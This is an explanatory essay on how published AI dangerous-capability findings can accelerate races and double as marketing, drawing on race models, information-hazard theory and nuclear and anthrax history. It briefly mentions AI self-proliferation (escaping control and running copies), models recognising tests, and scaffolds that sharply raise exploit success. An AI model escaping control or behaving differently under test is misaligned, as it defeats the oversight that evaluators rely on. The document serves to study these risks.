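# Dangerous-capability findings as accelerants of AI races and product marketing

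## How a warning about AI can speed AI up

A dangerous-capability finding is a published result showing that an AI system can do something that could cause serious harm, such as finding exploitable flaws in software, helping to make a weapon or automating AI research. The companies, nonprofits and government institutes that publish these findings mostly mean them as warnings, so that users, legislators and other developers will take precautions. But the same result is also evidence of how powerful the technology has become. Customers may decide that the product is worth buying, investors may value its maker more highly, and rival companies may conclude that they have fallen behind. If enough of them act on these conclusions, the danger described in the warning will arrive sooner.

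On April 7, 2026, the AI company Anthropic disclosed that Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. It restricted access to the model and started a programme to help defenders patch their systems. The chief executive of its competitor OpenAI later called the presentation "fear-based marketing". *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) treats this as a natural reading for a competitor, because a public warning reaches both defenders who can make an accident less likely and a rival eager to learn whether it is behind. Anthropic's announcement could have been entirely sincere and still have helped sell the product.

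### Who produces the findings, and in what form

Most findings come from a dangerous-capability evaluation, a test of whether a model has a particular harmful ability. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes these from alignment evaluations, which test whether a model is inclined to use its abilities harmfully. The paper's list of dangerous capabilities includes cyber-offence, deception, manipulation, political strategy, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning, building other AI systems, recognising a test as a test, and self-proliferation (escaping control and running copies of itself elsewhere). Its greatest concern is frontier models, the most capable in existence at a given time, because researchers understand new models least and stronger models can cause harm in more ways.

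A high score on a capability test does not by itself show that a model is dangerous. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, counts a skill as dangerous only when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". In one of the guide's biological examples, non-experts using a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In another, a laboratory trial with 153 participants, models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether people completed the multi-stage work. A headline about the protocols alone would exaggerate both the danger and the product's abilities.

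Developers test their own models, give outside researchers access to them, and sometimes submit them to independent auditors. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley then called ARC Evals, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for self-proliferation before their wider release. Governments also test models, and the UK AI Security Institute reported in May 2026 that the length of the cyber tasks frontier models can complete on their own was doubling every few months. Results appear in research papers, demonstrations, and system cards, which companies release alongside models to describe their tests and safeguards. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* recommends videos and interactive demos for policymakers and company leaders, with the test results attached as proof of rigour.

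Barnett and Thiergart (2024) explain in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that an evaluation can establish a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper bound. Completing a task shows that the model has the ability, but failing may only mean that the testers didn't find the right way to ask. Evidence of danger is therefore firmer than evidence of safety. It is also the evidence that a buyer or a competitor can use, which makes dangerous-capability findings unusually good publicity.

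### Five channels of acceleration

How well a warning sells a model to customers depends on the ability it describes. Security teams want software that finds flaws before attackers do, and CSIS notes that systems in a US defence agency's AI Cyber Challenge found 18 previously unknown vulnerabilities and produced 11 patches. A warning that a model is very good at finding flaws describes something those teams would pay for. Few lawful customers want help with a pathogen, so a warning about biological weapons probably sells a model only indirectly, as a sign that the model is generally capable.

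**Raising investors' estimates.** Investors can read the British doubling figure, a security statistic, as a growth rate. In *Is benchmarking AI capabilities positive EV?*, Charlie_Guthmann (2026) asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum whether measuring AI capabilities does more good than harm in expectation. Michael Dickens replied that measurement makes progress more apparent and so encourages investment, and he called faster development the biggest downside by far. This mechanism is plausible, but the thread offers only a few people's opinions and no data on funding.

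**Showing rivals what is possible and where they stand.** Results on dangerous capabilities often track a model's overall strength, and *Model evaluation for extreme risks* warns that competitors who see them could learn that they are behind and sacrifice safety to catch up. Results shared before a launch could also alert competitors to a coming product and lead them to rush their own. Even a rumour can prompt a rival to act. Ding cites OpenAI's account of starting a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. Those rumours concerned mathematics, not safety, but a warning from a serious laboratory is better evidence than a rumour. Information can also calm a rival who wrongly believes it is losing, and Emery-Xu, Park and Trager weigh this possibility in a formal model of technology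 races.

A state that learns what AI can do may want it for itself. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* lists new weapons programmes, offensive cyber operations and digital oppression of citizens as uses that published results might encourage. Public displays of technology have prompted states to act before. The Apollo programme was the American response to the embarrassment of Sputnik 1, the Soviet satellite that challenged the US claim to technological superiority.

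A good test of a dangerous ability also lets developers measure their progress towards it. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) points out that a quantitative test could provide "a guiding measure" for someone trying to build the capability. Developers can also train a model directly on the test questions. The methods testers use to draw out a model's best performance can greatly improve its results. On one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. With a new scaffold (the software around a model that supplies tools and organises its work) from a project called Naptime, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with repeated attempts, without any retraining. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats some research on assessing dangerous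 capabilities as a shared interest of competitors, but cautions that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share.

A publisher can leave out the technical details that would help someone misuse a finding. In April 2026, Anthropic sent the details of unpatched flaws privately to the people who could fix them, a practice called coordinated disclosure. But its announcement still summarized benchmark scores, and customers, investors and rivals can learn that a model is strong without seeing the technical details. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* suggests that developers could tell each other only that a model has passed some high threshold, and hold the finer results until deployment. This would give rivals less information about the model, but it would also leave outsiders with less to check.

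### Information hazards

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the standard terms for such harms. An information hazard is a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Four of the ways information can do this matter most for AI findings.

- A **data hazard** comes from specific content. Bostrom's examples are the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. A set of test questions that doubles as training material is a mild AI equivalent.
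- An **idea hazard** needs no details. A general idea may be all that a well-prepared developer requires, and sometimes the bare demonstration that a thing is possible makes someone else more likely to attempt it.
- An **attention hazard** can arise from facts that are already public. Someone looking for ways to do harm has far too many to choose from, and a list of society's worst vulnerabilities, drawn up in order to defend them, shortens the search.
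- A **signalling hazard** lies in what a statement, and the decision to make it, reveals about whoever makes it.

Bostrom illustrated signalling with scholars who avoid a subject because it attracts cranks, but the idea also applies readily to rival AI laboratories. Ding assumes that advanced projects produce dangerous results more often than less advanced ones. If so, a competitor can infer that a laboratory has made progress from its warning, even if the warning contains no technical instructions or performance figures.

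The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. Redaction can remove data, but it does little about an idea and nothing about attention once a warning has made the front pages. Silence is also risky, because an adversary who discovers an attempt to conceal something may conclude that it is valuable. Bostrom notes that clumsy suppression often backfires, as when *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir, became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it. He also thinks that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to do nothing, because the benefits of information may far outweigh its harms. His typology lists possible harms without trying to determine how common or serious they are, so calling a finding an information hazard is not in itself an argument against publishing it.

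Talk about competition can be hazardous in the same way. *AI race*, an encyclopedia-style entry on the EA Forum, notes that public leaders may hinder cooperation and worsen conflict by describing AI as a winner-take-all contest.

### Criti-hype

Bostrom's definition covers only true information. A different complaint about AI warnings is that they are false, or at least inflated, and that critics help companies by repeating them. Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, introduced the term "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay, *You're Doing It Wrong*, for criticism that accepts, and so spreads, a company's own claims about how powerful its product is. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, a podcast episode with Vinsel, applied the idea to predictions of AI catastrophe, suggesting that they come from people who are selling something.

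*To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on regulating AI systems that attempt impossible tasks, shows how criti-hype can do damage. Senator Jeff Merkley worried that emotion-recognition software would let governments identify dissidents in public places with great accuracy. Scientific evidence indicates that people do not express emotions uniformly enough for software to read them from faces. A law based on the senator's fear might ban the software at protests but let employers use it on job applicants. It would also endorse the manufacturers' claim that the software works, which would help them sell it elsewhere. The paper distinguishes "wishful worries" about a mythical version of a technology from the "actual agonies" that the real one causes.

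The charge of criti-hype applies only partly to dangerous-capability findings. It fits emotion recognition, where the ability does not exist. But when a model finds a flaw in real software and engineers confirm and patch it, the ability does exist, and a critic who accepts the company's claim has not been fooled. The charge then applies only to extrapolation, for example from laboratory protocols to epidemics, or from one kind of hacking to all kinds.

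People who dislike AI warnings sometimes complain that the warnings are exaggerated and also worry that they are information hazards. These objections are in some tension, because publishing a warning about an imaginary ability cannot teach a rival how to get it. The warning can still attract money and start a race, since companies and governments act on what they believe. So a critic can consistently say that a warning is exaggerated and that it speeds up AI, but only if the speedup comes from people believing the warning, not from learning how to build the ability.

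### What would have happened anyway

The warning value of a finding is the harm avoided because it led companies, governments or the public to take precautions they would not otherwise have taken, or to take them sooner. Its acceleration harm is the harm added because it made AI development faster or less careful. Both are hard to estimate, mostly because they depend on what would have happened if nobody had published the finding.

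Judging whether a warning sped up AI development requires knowing who learned something new from it, what they then did, and whether and when they would have done it anyway. Timing matters because a warning may speed rivals up only slightly. If a company releases a model to everyone two weeks after publishing a warning about it, rivals can soon learn most of what they need by using the model, so the warning saves them only about two weeks. But when a company restricts the model to chosen users, the warning may be nearly all that outsiders have to go on, and it can change what they believe for months.

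A launch that follows a warning about AI might have happened at the same time without it. OpenAI expanded a programme giving trusted users access to its cybersecurity tools shortly after Anthropic's April 2026 announcement, but the programme had been running since February, and Ding concludes that public records cannot establish whether Anthropic's disclosure altered OpenAI's release schedule. Competing laboratories use similar methods and reach similar abilities at similar times, so one company's warning will often come just before another company's launch even if neither influences the other. A lack of public evidence does not rule out influence either, because a company could move a launch from June to May in response to something it read without leaving any public trace.

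Ding advises comparing the dates of a rival's actions with the computing and deployment schedules it had already made, and separating a push for greater capability from a wider release of defensive tools, which does not carry the same risk. Outsiders rarely see those schedules, so the next best evidence is a company's own statement of why it acted, as with OpenAI and the Navier–Stokes rumours, though the company may have reasons to slant its account.

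Dickens doubts that dangerous-capability findings often work as warnings. When safety advocates raise concerns about a new result, he writes, "the people with the actual power continue to ignore them". His examples are findings after which companies kept building and releasing models. That is a high bar, since a finding can lead to better safeguards or restricted access without stopping a release. Barnett and Thiergart, who are otherwise sceptical of evaluations, think worrying results can build support for safety requirements and oversight by giving people who debate regulation some shared facts. Paul Christiano went further in his 2023 essay *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, where he judged that sharing such information significantly improves society's ability to handle the risks.

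The effects of publishing a warning matter more if time is short. Suppose that adequate safeguards take 24 months to build and that dangerous systems are 26 months away. A finding that brings the systems forward by three months leaves the safeguards a month late. If the systems were ten years away, the same three months would hardly matter. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024), a theoretical model of AI testing, describes a related problem in which competition may substantially shorten the time available to build tests for the most severe dangers, and those tests suffer most if they take longest to design. But a short timeline also makes warnings more valuable. If the systems were 22 months away, a finding that drew in enough people to finish the safeguards in 21 would mean they were ready in time. A single publication could speed up both the systems and the safeguards,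 and when the margin is this small, an error of a few weeks in estimating either effect could reverse the decision on whether to publish.

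## What models of technology races say about revealing capabilities

Economists and AI researchers have used mathematical models of races to study how rivals react to news of each other's strength. In these models, each competitor can move faster by taking less care. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar trade-off in practice, noting that a developer who delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. In the models, learning a rival's strength can make a competitor either more or less careful, depending mostly on how close the two are and how much the outcome depends on luck.

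### A race that the highest score always wins

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) describes a model that later researchers have built on. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

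A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e (enmity) measures how much the team minds losing. At e = 0 it doesn't care who builds the AI, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Safety can only vary between 0 and 1, so if the maximum capability, µ, is large, differences in capability usually decide the race and a team gains little by skimping on precautions. If µ is small, skimping can easily win the race.

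Armstrong and colleagues looked for the equilibrium under three assumptions about what the teams know. At equilibrium, no team can do better by changing only its own safety level.

- With no information, no team knows any capability, even its own. All n teams choose the same safety level, µ/(en).
- With private information, each team knows only its own capability, and chooses c/(en − e + 1). Weak teams therefore take the most risk.
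- With public information, every team knows every capability, and the winner's safety depends on its lead over the next team.

In each case the safety level stops at 1 if the formula gives more.

In the public case, suppose two teams' capabilities differ by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the weaker team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ, its chance of avoiding a disaster. Losing is worth s(1 − e), because the leader avoids a disaster with probability s and the loser then gets 1 − e. The weaker team accepts defeat as long as s − Δ is no more than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants to be as safe as possible while still winning, so it chooses Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e exceeds 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same rule.

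Suppose that enmity is 0.5 and the gap is 0.2. The leader's safety is then 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. If the leader raised its safety to 0.6, the weaker team could win with a safety level just under 0.4. Winning that way would be worth almost 0.4 to the weaker team, compared with 0.3 for losing, so it would cut its precautions and overtake. With a gap of 0.6, the formula gives 1.2, and the leader can be completely safe. The weaker team would have to cut its safety below 0.4 to win, which would be worth less than 0.4 to it, while letting a safe leader win is worth 0.5.

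Suppose the leader has a capability of 0.9 and at first doesn't know its rival's. The private-information formula gives the leader a safety level of 0.6, which means a 40% chance of disaster. If both teams' capabilities become public and the rival turns out to be at 0.7, the leader's safety level falls to 0.4 and the chance of disaster rises to 60%. If the rival is at 0.3, the leader's safety level rises to 1 and there is no chance of disaster.

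Armstrong and colleagues conclude that danger increases as teams learn more about capabilities, including their own. Their formulas only partly support this. The formulas give the following chances of disaster for two teams, averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have.

| Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (µ) | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
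| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Risk is always lowest when no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own. But a company that has tested its own model knows something about its capabilities, so the useful comparison for published findings is between private and public information. Making capabilities public raises the risk in two of these four cases, makes no difference in one and lowers it in the other. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge this last case as an exception, which arises when enmity and µ are both low. Under private information, a winner takes big risks only if it is weak, which requires every team to be weak, and that quickly becomes unlikely as µ grows. Under public information, a winner takes big risks if the top two teams are close in capability.

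Lower enmity always reduces the risk in this model, which is why Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust and merging projects. With enmity of 0.5, µ of 1 and public information, the chance of disaster rises from 42% with two teams to 53% with three and 67% with five. More teams also make the race more dangerous when nobody has any information. Under private information, extra teams can make it safer if µ is high, because the winner of a larger field is less likely to be weak.

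### When luck helps to decide the winner

In this model, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) instead lets luck affect the outcome. Its model has two states competing for a dangerous military technology, and a parameter m, called decisiveness, that sets how strongly a small lead raises the chance of winning. When m is 0, each state has an even chance of winning. A state with a lead of 0.2 in its score wins 55% of the time if m is 1, and 88% of the time if m is 10. As m grows without limit, the state with the higher score always wins and the leader's safety returns to Δ/e.

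Luck makes the biggest difference when the competitors are evenly matched. In Armstrong and colleagues' race, two equal teams that know they are equal take no precautions, because the slightest cut in safety wins. With luck, a small cut raises a state's chance of winning by only m/4 times the size of the cut. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, where s is the safety level and e is enmity. The cut also lowers expected safety by half its size, because each state wins half the time. The gain and the loss balance at a safety level of 2/(me). With enmity at 0.5, that is 0.4 when m is 10, and complete safety when m is 4 or less. Two competitors can therefore know that they are equal and still be careful, if reducing safety is unlikely to change who wins.

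At very low decisiveness, the race is therefore safe whatever the competitors know. As decisiveness rises, private information is at first the most dangerous, because a competitor may wrongly fear that it is behind. Public information becomes the most dangerous only in highly decisive races. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, this happens at m = 6. Even then, publicity may add little danger. If the stronger side always wins, the same settings give a chance of disaster just under 50% whether information is private or public.

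In another version of the model, the loser can also cause accidents, for instance by running its own risky tests. This makes the race more dangerous in all three information states. Each competitor gets less of the benefit of its own precautions, so it takes fewer, much as countries underinvest in cutting carbon emissions. If winner and loser affect overall safety equally and enmity is 0.9, competitors with no information can cut their safety by 45%. A laggard that hurries to reproduce a dangerous result could therefore do serious harm even if it loses.

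Two Cold War episodes illustrate the effects of private and public information. In October 1957, Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built its own as fast as it could. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that credible information about Soviet strength might have prevented this race. The launch of Sputnik 1, also in October 1957, was a public demonstration by a close competitor, and it led President Eisenhower to give new priority to the delayed American satellite programme, which succeeded four months later. These cases show that the mechanisms are plausible, but they were chosen as illustrations and can't test the model.

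The advice to publish or keep quiet depends on how decisive AI development is, and nobody has measured that. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low in new and uncertain fields and to rise as a technology matures, as it did in the wartime race for the atomic bomb. They also expect it to be high when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one. Companies often build frontier models by improving and enlarging earlier ones, which suggests a fairly decisive race. But a company can't be sure that its next training run will work, or that a rival won't find a better method first.

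### When a company chooses whether to warn

A dangerous-capability finding gives rivals information about one company, which still may not know how strong they are. The decision to publish is also a signal. In Ding's model, which includes both features, one laboratory has verified evidence of a hazard and decides whether to announce it, and a rival then decides whether to accelerate its research. An announcement makes rushing look less attractive because it confirms the hazard, but it also makes catching up look more valuable because it suggests that the laboratory has made progress. Ding assumes that the rival still has a chance to catch up, since news of an insurmountable lead would discourage it from accelerating.

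In his numerical example, 70% of laboratories with a dangerous result are technically advanced, and a rival benefits from accelerating if it thinks the laboratory is at least 60% likely to be advanced. If every laboratory had to publish its results, the rival would always accelerate. When publication is voluntary, only 18% of advanced laboratories publish, against 28% of the others, because they have more to lose when a rival speeds up. A voluntary warning is therefore weaker evidence that a laboratory is advanced, and the rival accelerates after 61% of warnings. Defensive work following each warning lowers the probability of an accident by three percentage points and each acceleration raises it by four, so on average the warnings make an accident slightly less likely.

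That result depends on why laboratories publish. Ding proves that voluntary warnings reduce the overall risk of an accident if a laboratory's only reward for publishing is a lower risk of an accident that would also hurt it. Otherwise the laboratory would have no reason to verify the evidence and provoke a rival. Publicity and subsidies remove this guarantee. When Ding raises the total reward for publishing from 4 to 7, in the model's units, more laboratories issue warnings, but the rival accelerates after every warning and accidents become more likely. A company that wins customers with a warning has this kind of outside reward, so the marketing value of a warning can affect the risk of an accident even when the warning is true.

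With the reward at 4, adding a confidential channel to defenders cuts the rate of acceleration after a public warning from 61% to about 8%, because advanced laboratories then have another way to report. Ding chose the parameters behind these percentages to illustrate the mechanism, so they are weak evidence of how large the effect would be among real companies.

### Bigger prizes, new entrants and more money

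A finding may also make competitors think there is more to gain from winning. Armstrong and colleagues fixed the value of success at 1, so their model can represent a bigger prize only as higher enmity. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that enmity can be high either because the competitors are bitter rivals or because the technology would give the winner a great advantage. A finding that makes AI look more powerful could therefore raise enmity even between companies that aren't hostile to each other. If it raises enmity too much, news that the leader is far ahead is no longer reassuring. In the worked example, a gap of 0.6 allowed the leader to be completely safe when enmity was 0.5. If the finding that reveals the gap also raises enmity to 1, the leader's safety drops to 0.6 and the chance of disaster rises from zero to 40%.

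Neither of these models allows a warning to attract new competitors. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they took budgets, and therefore participation, as given. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats the race as a contest between two equal players, though it concedes that private companies and smaller states may also take part. Armstrong and colleagues' result on the number of teams suggests that new entrants would add danger, but it assumes that a newcomer is as likely as any other team to be strong. Under public information, the leader's safety depends only on its closest rival, so a start-up that enters far behind makes no difference until it reaches the top two.

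Entry is also expensive. Naudé and Dimitri's *The race for an artificial general intelligence* (2019) modelled a winner-takes-all race in which competitors must pay for research. It found that only the most competitive teams would take part, and concluded that there would probably never be very many contenders. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci's *AI Safety and Competition* found that competition can cause premature deployment, but also too little entry, because firms wait to learn from their rivals' experiments. If some firms are waiting for that reason, a published finding could give them the information they need to enter. It could also deter them if the danger looks bad enough.

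*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed human abilities across a wide range of tasks. In the model, each firm devotes a larger share to speed as more firms join. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe depends on the number of firms. With few enough firms, extra money can make AGI safer because each firm can spend more on safety as well as speed.

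When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, because a catastrophe would hurt them whether or not they took part. As Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". A frightening result might not deter firms in this position. If a warning attracts investment, it shortens the time available for preparation. The investment could still make AGI itself safer if it goes to existing firms in a small field, but funding additional firms would push resources towards speed.

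### Transparency when rivals can respond

The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose their safety levels once and cannot react to each other. Transparency matters more for restraint in models that follow a race over time. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) considers two firms that can each stop developing a dangerous technology for good. When the danger is high enough, each would prefer to stop if the other did. If each sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. If they find out too slowly, both may race on until disaster is certain. But finding out sooner can backfire when the firms only partly trust each other, because each may wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself.

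A later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), models firms that can slow down, pause and start again. It finds that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their internal capabilities until deployment, since a cheating firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. This result supports continuous monitoring more than occasional warnings. A firm considering a pause needs to know that its rival has slowed down, and a dangerous-capability finding is usually evidence that the rival has advanced.

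Full openness about research has a still stronger effect in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), which models the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The model assumes that three racing laboratories get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Both figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A common rule limiting research would stretch the period to 69 months and reduce the chance of catastrophe to about 4%. Gan calculates that if every laboratory published its capability findings at once, all of them would choose the slower pace without a rule, because none could get ahead and each would bear all the extra hazard that its own research created.

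Gan describes research that rivals can use, so that all the laboratories work from the same frontier. A typical warning demonstrates an ability but withholds the method, so it reveals the publisher's lead without reducing it. This is close to the opposite of what Gan's result requires. Gan notes that real releases of research also fall short of the ideal because they come late, leave some work private and reach foreign competitors.

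In an EA Forum summary of their work, Emery-Xu and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on any one model, including their own, and urge readers to test a model's assumptions against real races. They observed in 2022 that leading AI laboratories regularly published capability results and still invested significantly in safety, contrary to what Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants in a two-player race chose between safe development and a faster, unsafe kind, and falling behind made them more likely to choose the unsafe kind. This is a reason to doubt that a laggard who learns of a rival's lead will accept defeat. However, the participants risked only a setback of their own, while an AI disaster could hurt everyone in the race and many people outside it.

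## Warnings read by governments: the atomic bomb, biological weapons and AI

In the race models, every competitor already knows there is a race. Real governments have had to find out, sometimes from a warning. The archives on the atomic bomb show fairly well what officials read and when. Journalists and soldiers recovered some of al-Qaeda's files on biological weapons. The evidence on AI is newer, and there is much less of it.

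### The atomic bomb

The Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission at the end of 1938. A uranium nucleus releases neutrons when it splits, and if enough of these split other nuclei, they start a chain reaction. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, saw that this might make a bomb possible and asked colleagues abroad to stop publishing on the subject. A French group published anyway in the spring of 1939. Szilard then decided to warn the American government and helped draft a letter for Albert Einstein to sign.

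In *Letter from Albert Einstein to FDR, 8/2/39*, Einstein (1939) told President Roosevelt that recent work by Szilard and Enrico Fermi led him to expect uranium to become an important source of energy "in the immediate future". He asked for "watchfulness and, if necessary, quick action". He warned that a single uranium bomb might destroy a whole port, though he thought it might be too heavy for an aircraft and have to travel by boat. This was a forecast, since nobody had yet produced a chain reaction. He also warned that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized.

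The outbreak of war delayed the letter until mid-October. Roosevelt then ordered action that eventually led to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb, according to the introduction to an archive's copy of *Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt* (1939). The first result was an advisory committee, which secured $6,000 for experiments and made slow progress for almost two years.

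A British calculation did more to change American policy. In March 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists in Birmingham, worked out that a bomb made of the rare isotope uranium-235 would need very little material. Most physicists had assumed it would take tons. By July 1941 a British government committee had concluded that about 25 pounds would be enough. Its report reached American officials that year, and in October Roosevelt approved a much larger effort.

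The British findings would probably have reached Washington in 1941 even without Einstein's letter. The letter may have brought Fermi's reactor work forward, perhaps by a year, but it did not by itself produce a bomb programme. Warnings still mattered. Frisch and Peierls were also trying to alert a government to what Germany might do, and their warning was more effective because it contained a number officials could use for planning.

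Fear of a German bomb had justified the Manhattan Project, so evidence that Germany had none might have ended it. In November 1944, the Alsos mission, an Allied team investigating German nuclear research, seized papers in Strasbourg. Samuel Goudsmit, its scientific head, concluded from them that Germany had no serious bomb programme. Some of his colleagues may have remained worried. The Rider Institute's *Forgotten Creators* (2025) reprints a letter of March 1945 in which Gerard Kuiper, another member of the mission, feared that Germany could still win with "certain high explosives". The compilation, which takes a revisionist view of German wartime science, interprets this as a fear of nuclear weapons, though Kuiper did not name them in that passage.

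The finding did not stop the work. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project at the end of 1944 because Germany had given up its bomb project, but almost none of his colleagues followed him. Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first test. By then the project employed more than 100,000 people and had a different target. Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed in September 1944, before Goudsmit saw the Strasbourg papers, that they might use the bomb against Japan. The warning about Germany had helped to start the programme, but the work no longer depended on a German threat, so correcting the warning made little difference.

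### The missing papers

In 1940 American physicists agreed to withhold papers on fission, as Szilard had wanted, and the subject largely disappeared from their journals. According to the Linda Hall Library, the young Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov searched the journals in 1942 and found that nobody in England, the United States or Germany had published on fission for two years. Flyorov, who had helped discover that uranium nuclei sometimes split spontaneously, wrote to Stalin that both the Germans and the Anglo-Americans must be working on a bomb, and that the Soviet Union needed its own.

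Flyorov could draw this conclusion only because physicists had published so much about fission before they stopped. The war might have explained the silence, since it had taken many physicists away from their usual research. But fission was an exciting new subject, and its complete disappearance was stronger evidence than a few missing papers would have been. Similarly, if a laboratory publishes dangerous-capability findings about every new model and then stops, its rivals might guess that it has found something, though they would not learn what.

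It is less clear how much Flyorov influenced the Soviet program. Soviet spies in London had reported on British nuclear work in the autumn of 1941, months before his letter to Stalin. The government resumed uranium research in September 1942 and put Igor Kurchatov in charge the following year. According to Scientific Russia's short biography, *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, the authorities recalled Flyorov from the front in 1943, once intelligence had confirmed that Western scientists were working on a nuclear project.

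Soviet scientists had also thought of a bomb independently of the silence. The Academy of Sciences set up a uranium commission in 1940. In February 1941, Maslov urged the Soviet defence chief to organise work on atomic energy for military purposes (*Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*, 1941). He argued that a chain reaction was possible, relying on Soviet research and many recent papers, most of them from abroad. Open publication therefore helped Soviet physicists see that a bomb might be possible, before the later silence helped one of them realise that other countries were building it.

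Neither was enough to make Stalin hurry. *Soviet nuclear espionage in the USA during world War II* portrays him and his foreign minister, Molotov, as considering atomic bombs relatively unimportant in a full-scale war, even while their agents collected information about them. The article also credits a Soviet interview with the Danish physicist Niels Bohr in November 1945 with providing the missing information for a bomb. That is doubtful, because Bohr's answers added little to the official history of the Manhattan Project that the US government had published in August. The Soviet programme became a top priority only after the bombing of Hiroshima showed publicly that the weapon worked. Espionage and rivalry would almost certainly have produced a Soviet bomb without Flyorov's letter. His case shows that secrecy failed to hide the existence of the American project, but it doesn't show that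 this failure brought the Soviet bomb much sooner.

### Al-Qaeda's anthrax programme

People who worry about information hazards often cite a message that Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, wrote on April 15, 1999. It is one of the few documents in which someone seeking a weapon of mass destruction explained where the idea came from.

Alan Cullison, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, obtained Zawahiri's message by luck when he bought two second-hand computers in Kabul for $1,100 in late 2001. ArtsJournal (2004), drawing on Cullison's own account in the *Atlantic*, reports that someone had stolen them from al-Qaeda's central office the night before the city fell. The desktop held nearly a thousand documents dating back to 1997, and Zawahiri had been its main user. Pita and Gunaratna's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*, published by the Combating Terrorism Center, gives a slightly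 different origin. It reports that the seller told Cullison the computers came from the office of Muhammad Atef, al-Qaeda's military chief and the recipient of the message. Bergen's *The Osama bin Laden I Know* prints an excerpt with the same sender, recipient and date, but the excerpt comes from the same computer, so it is not independent confirmation.

The thief had a reason to exaggerate the importance of what he was selling. Better evidence that the message is genuine comes from letters that searchers found near Kandahar, in which a Pakistani microbiologist, Abdur Rauf Ahmed, wrote to Zawahiri about setting up an anthrax laboratory. The letters closely match the plan in the message.

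Zawahiri told Atef that he had read most of a book about such weapons and listed some important facts from it. He wrote that their enemies had been thinking about these weapons since before the First World War, but that al-Qaeda had noticed them only "when the enemy drew our attention to them", through frequent warnings about how easy they were to make from common materials. He added that these weapons were as destructive as nuclear weapons, that victims might not discover an attack for days, and that defence was very difficult. He proposed finding a specialist and attached references to articles in *Science* and *The New England Journal of Medicine*.

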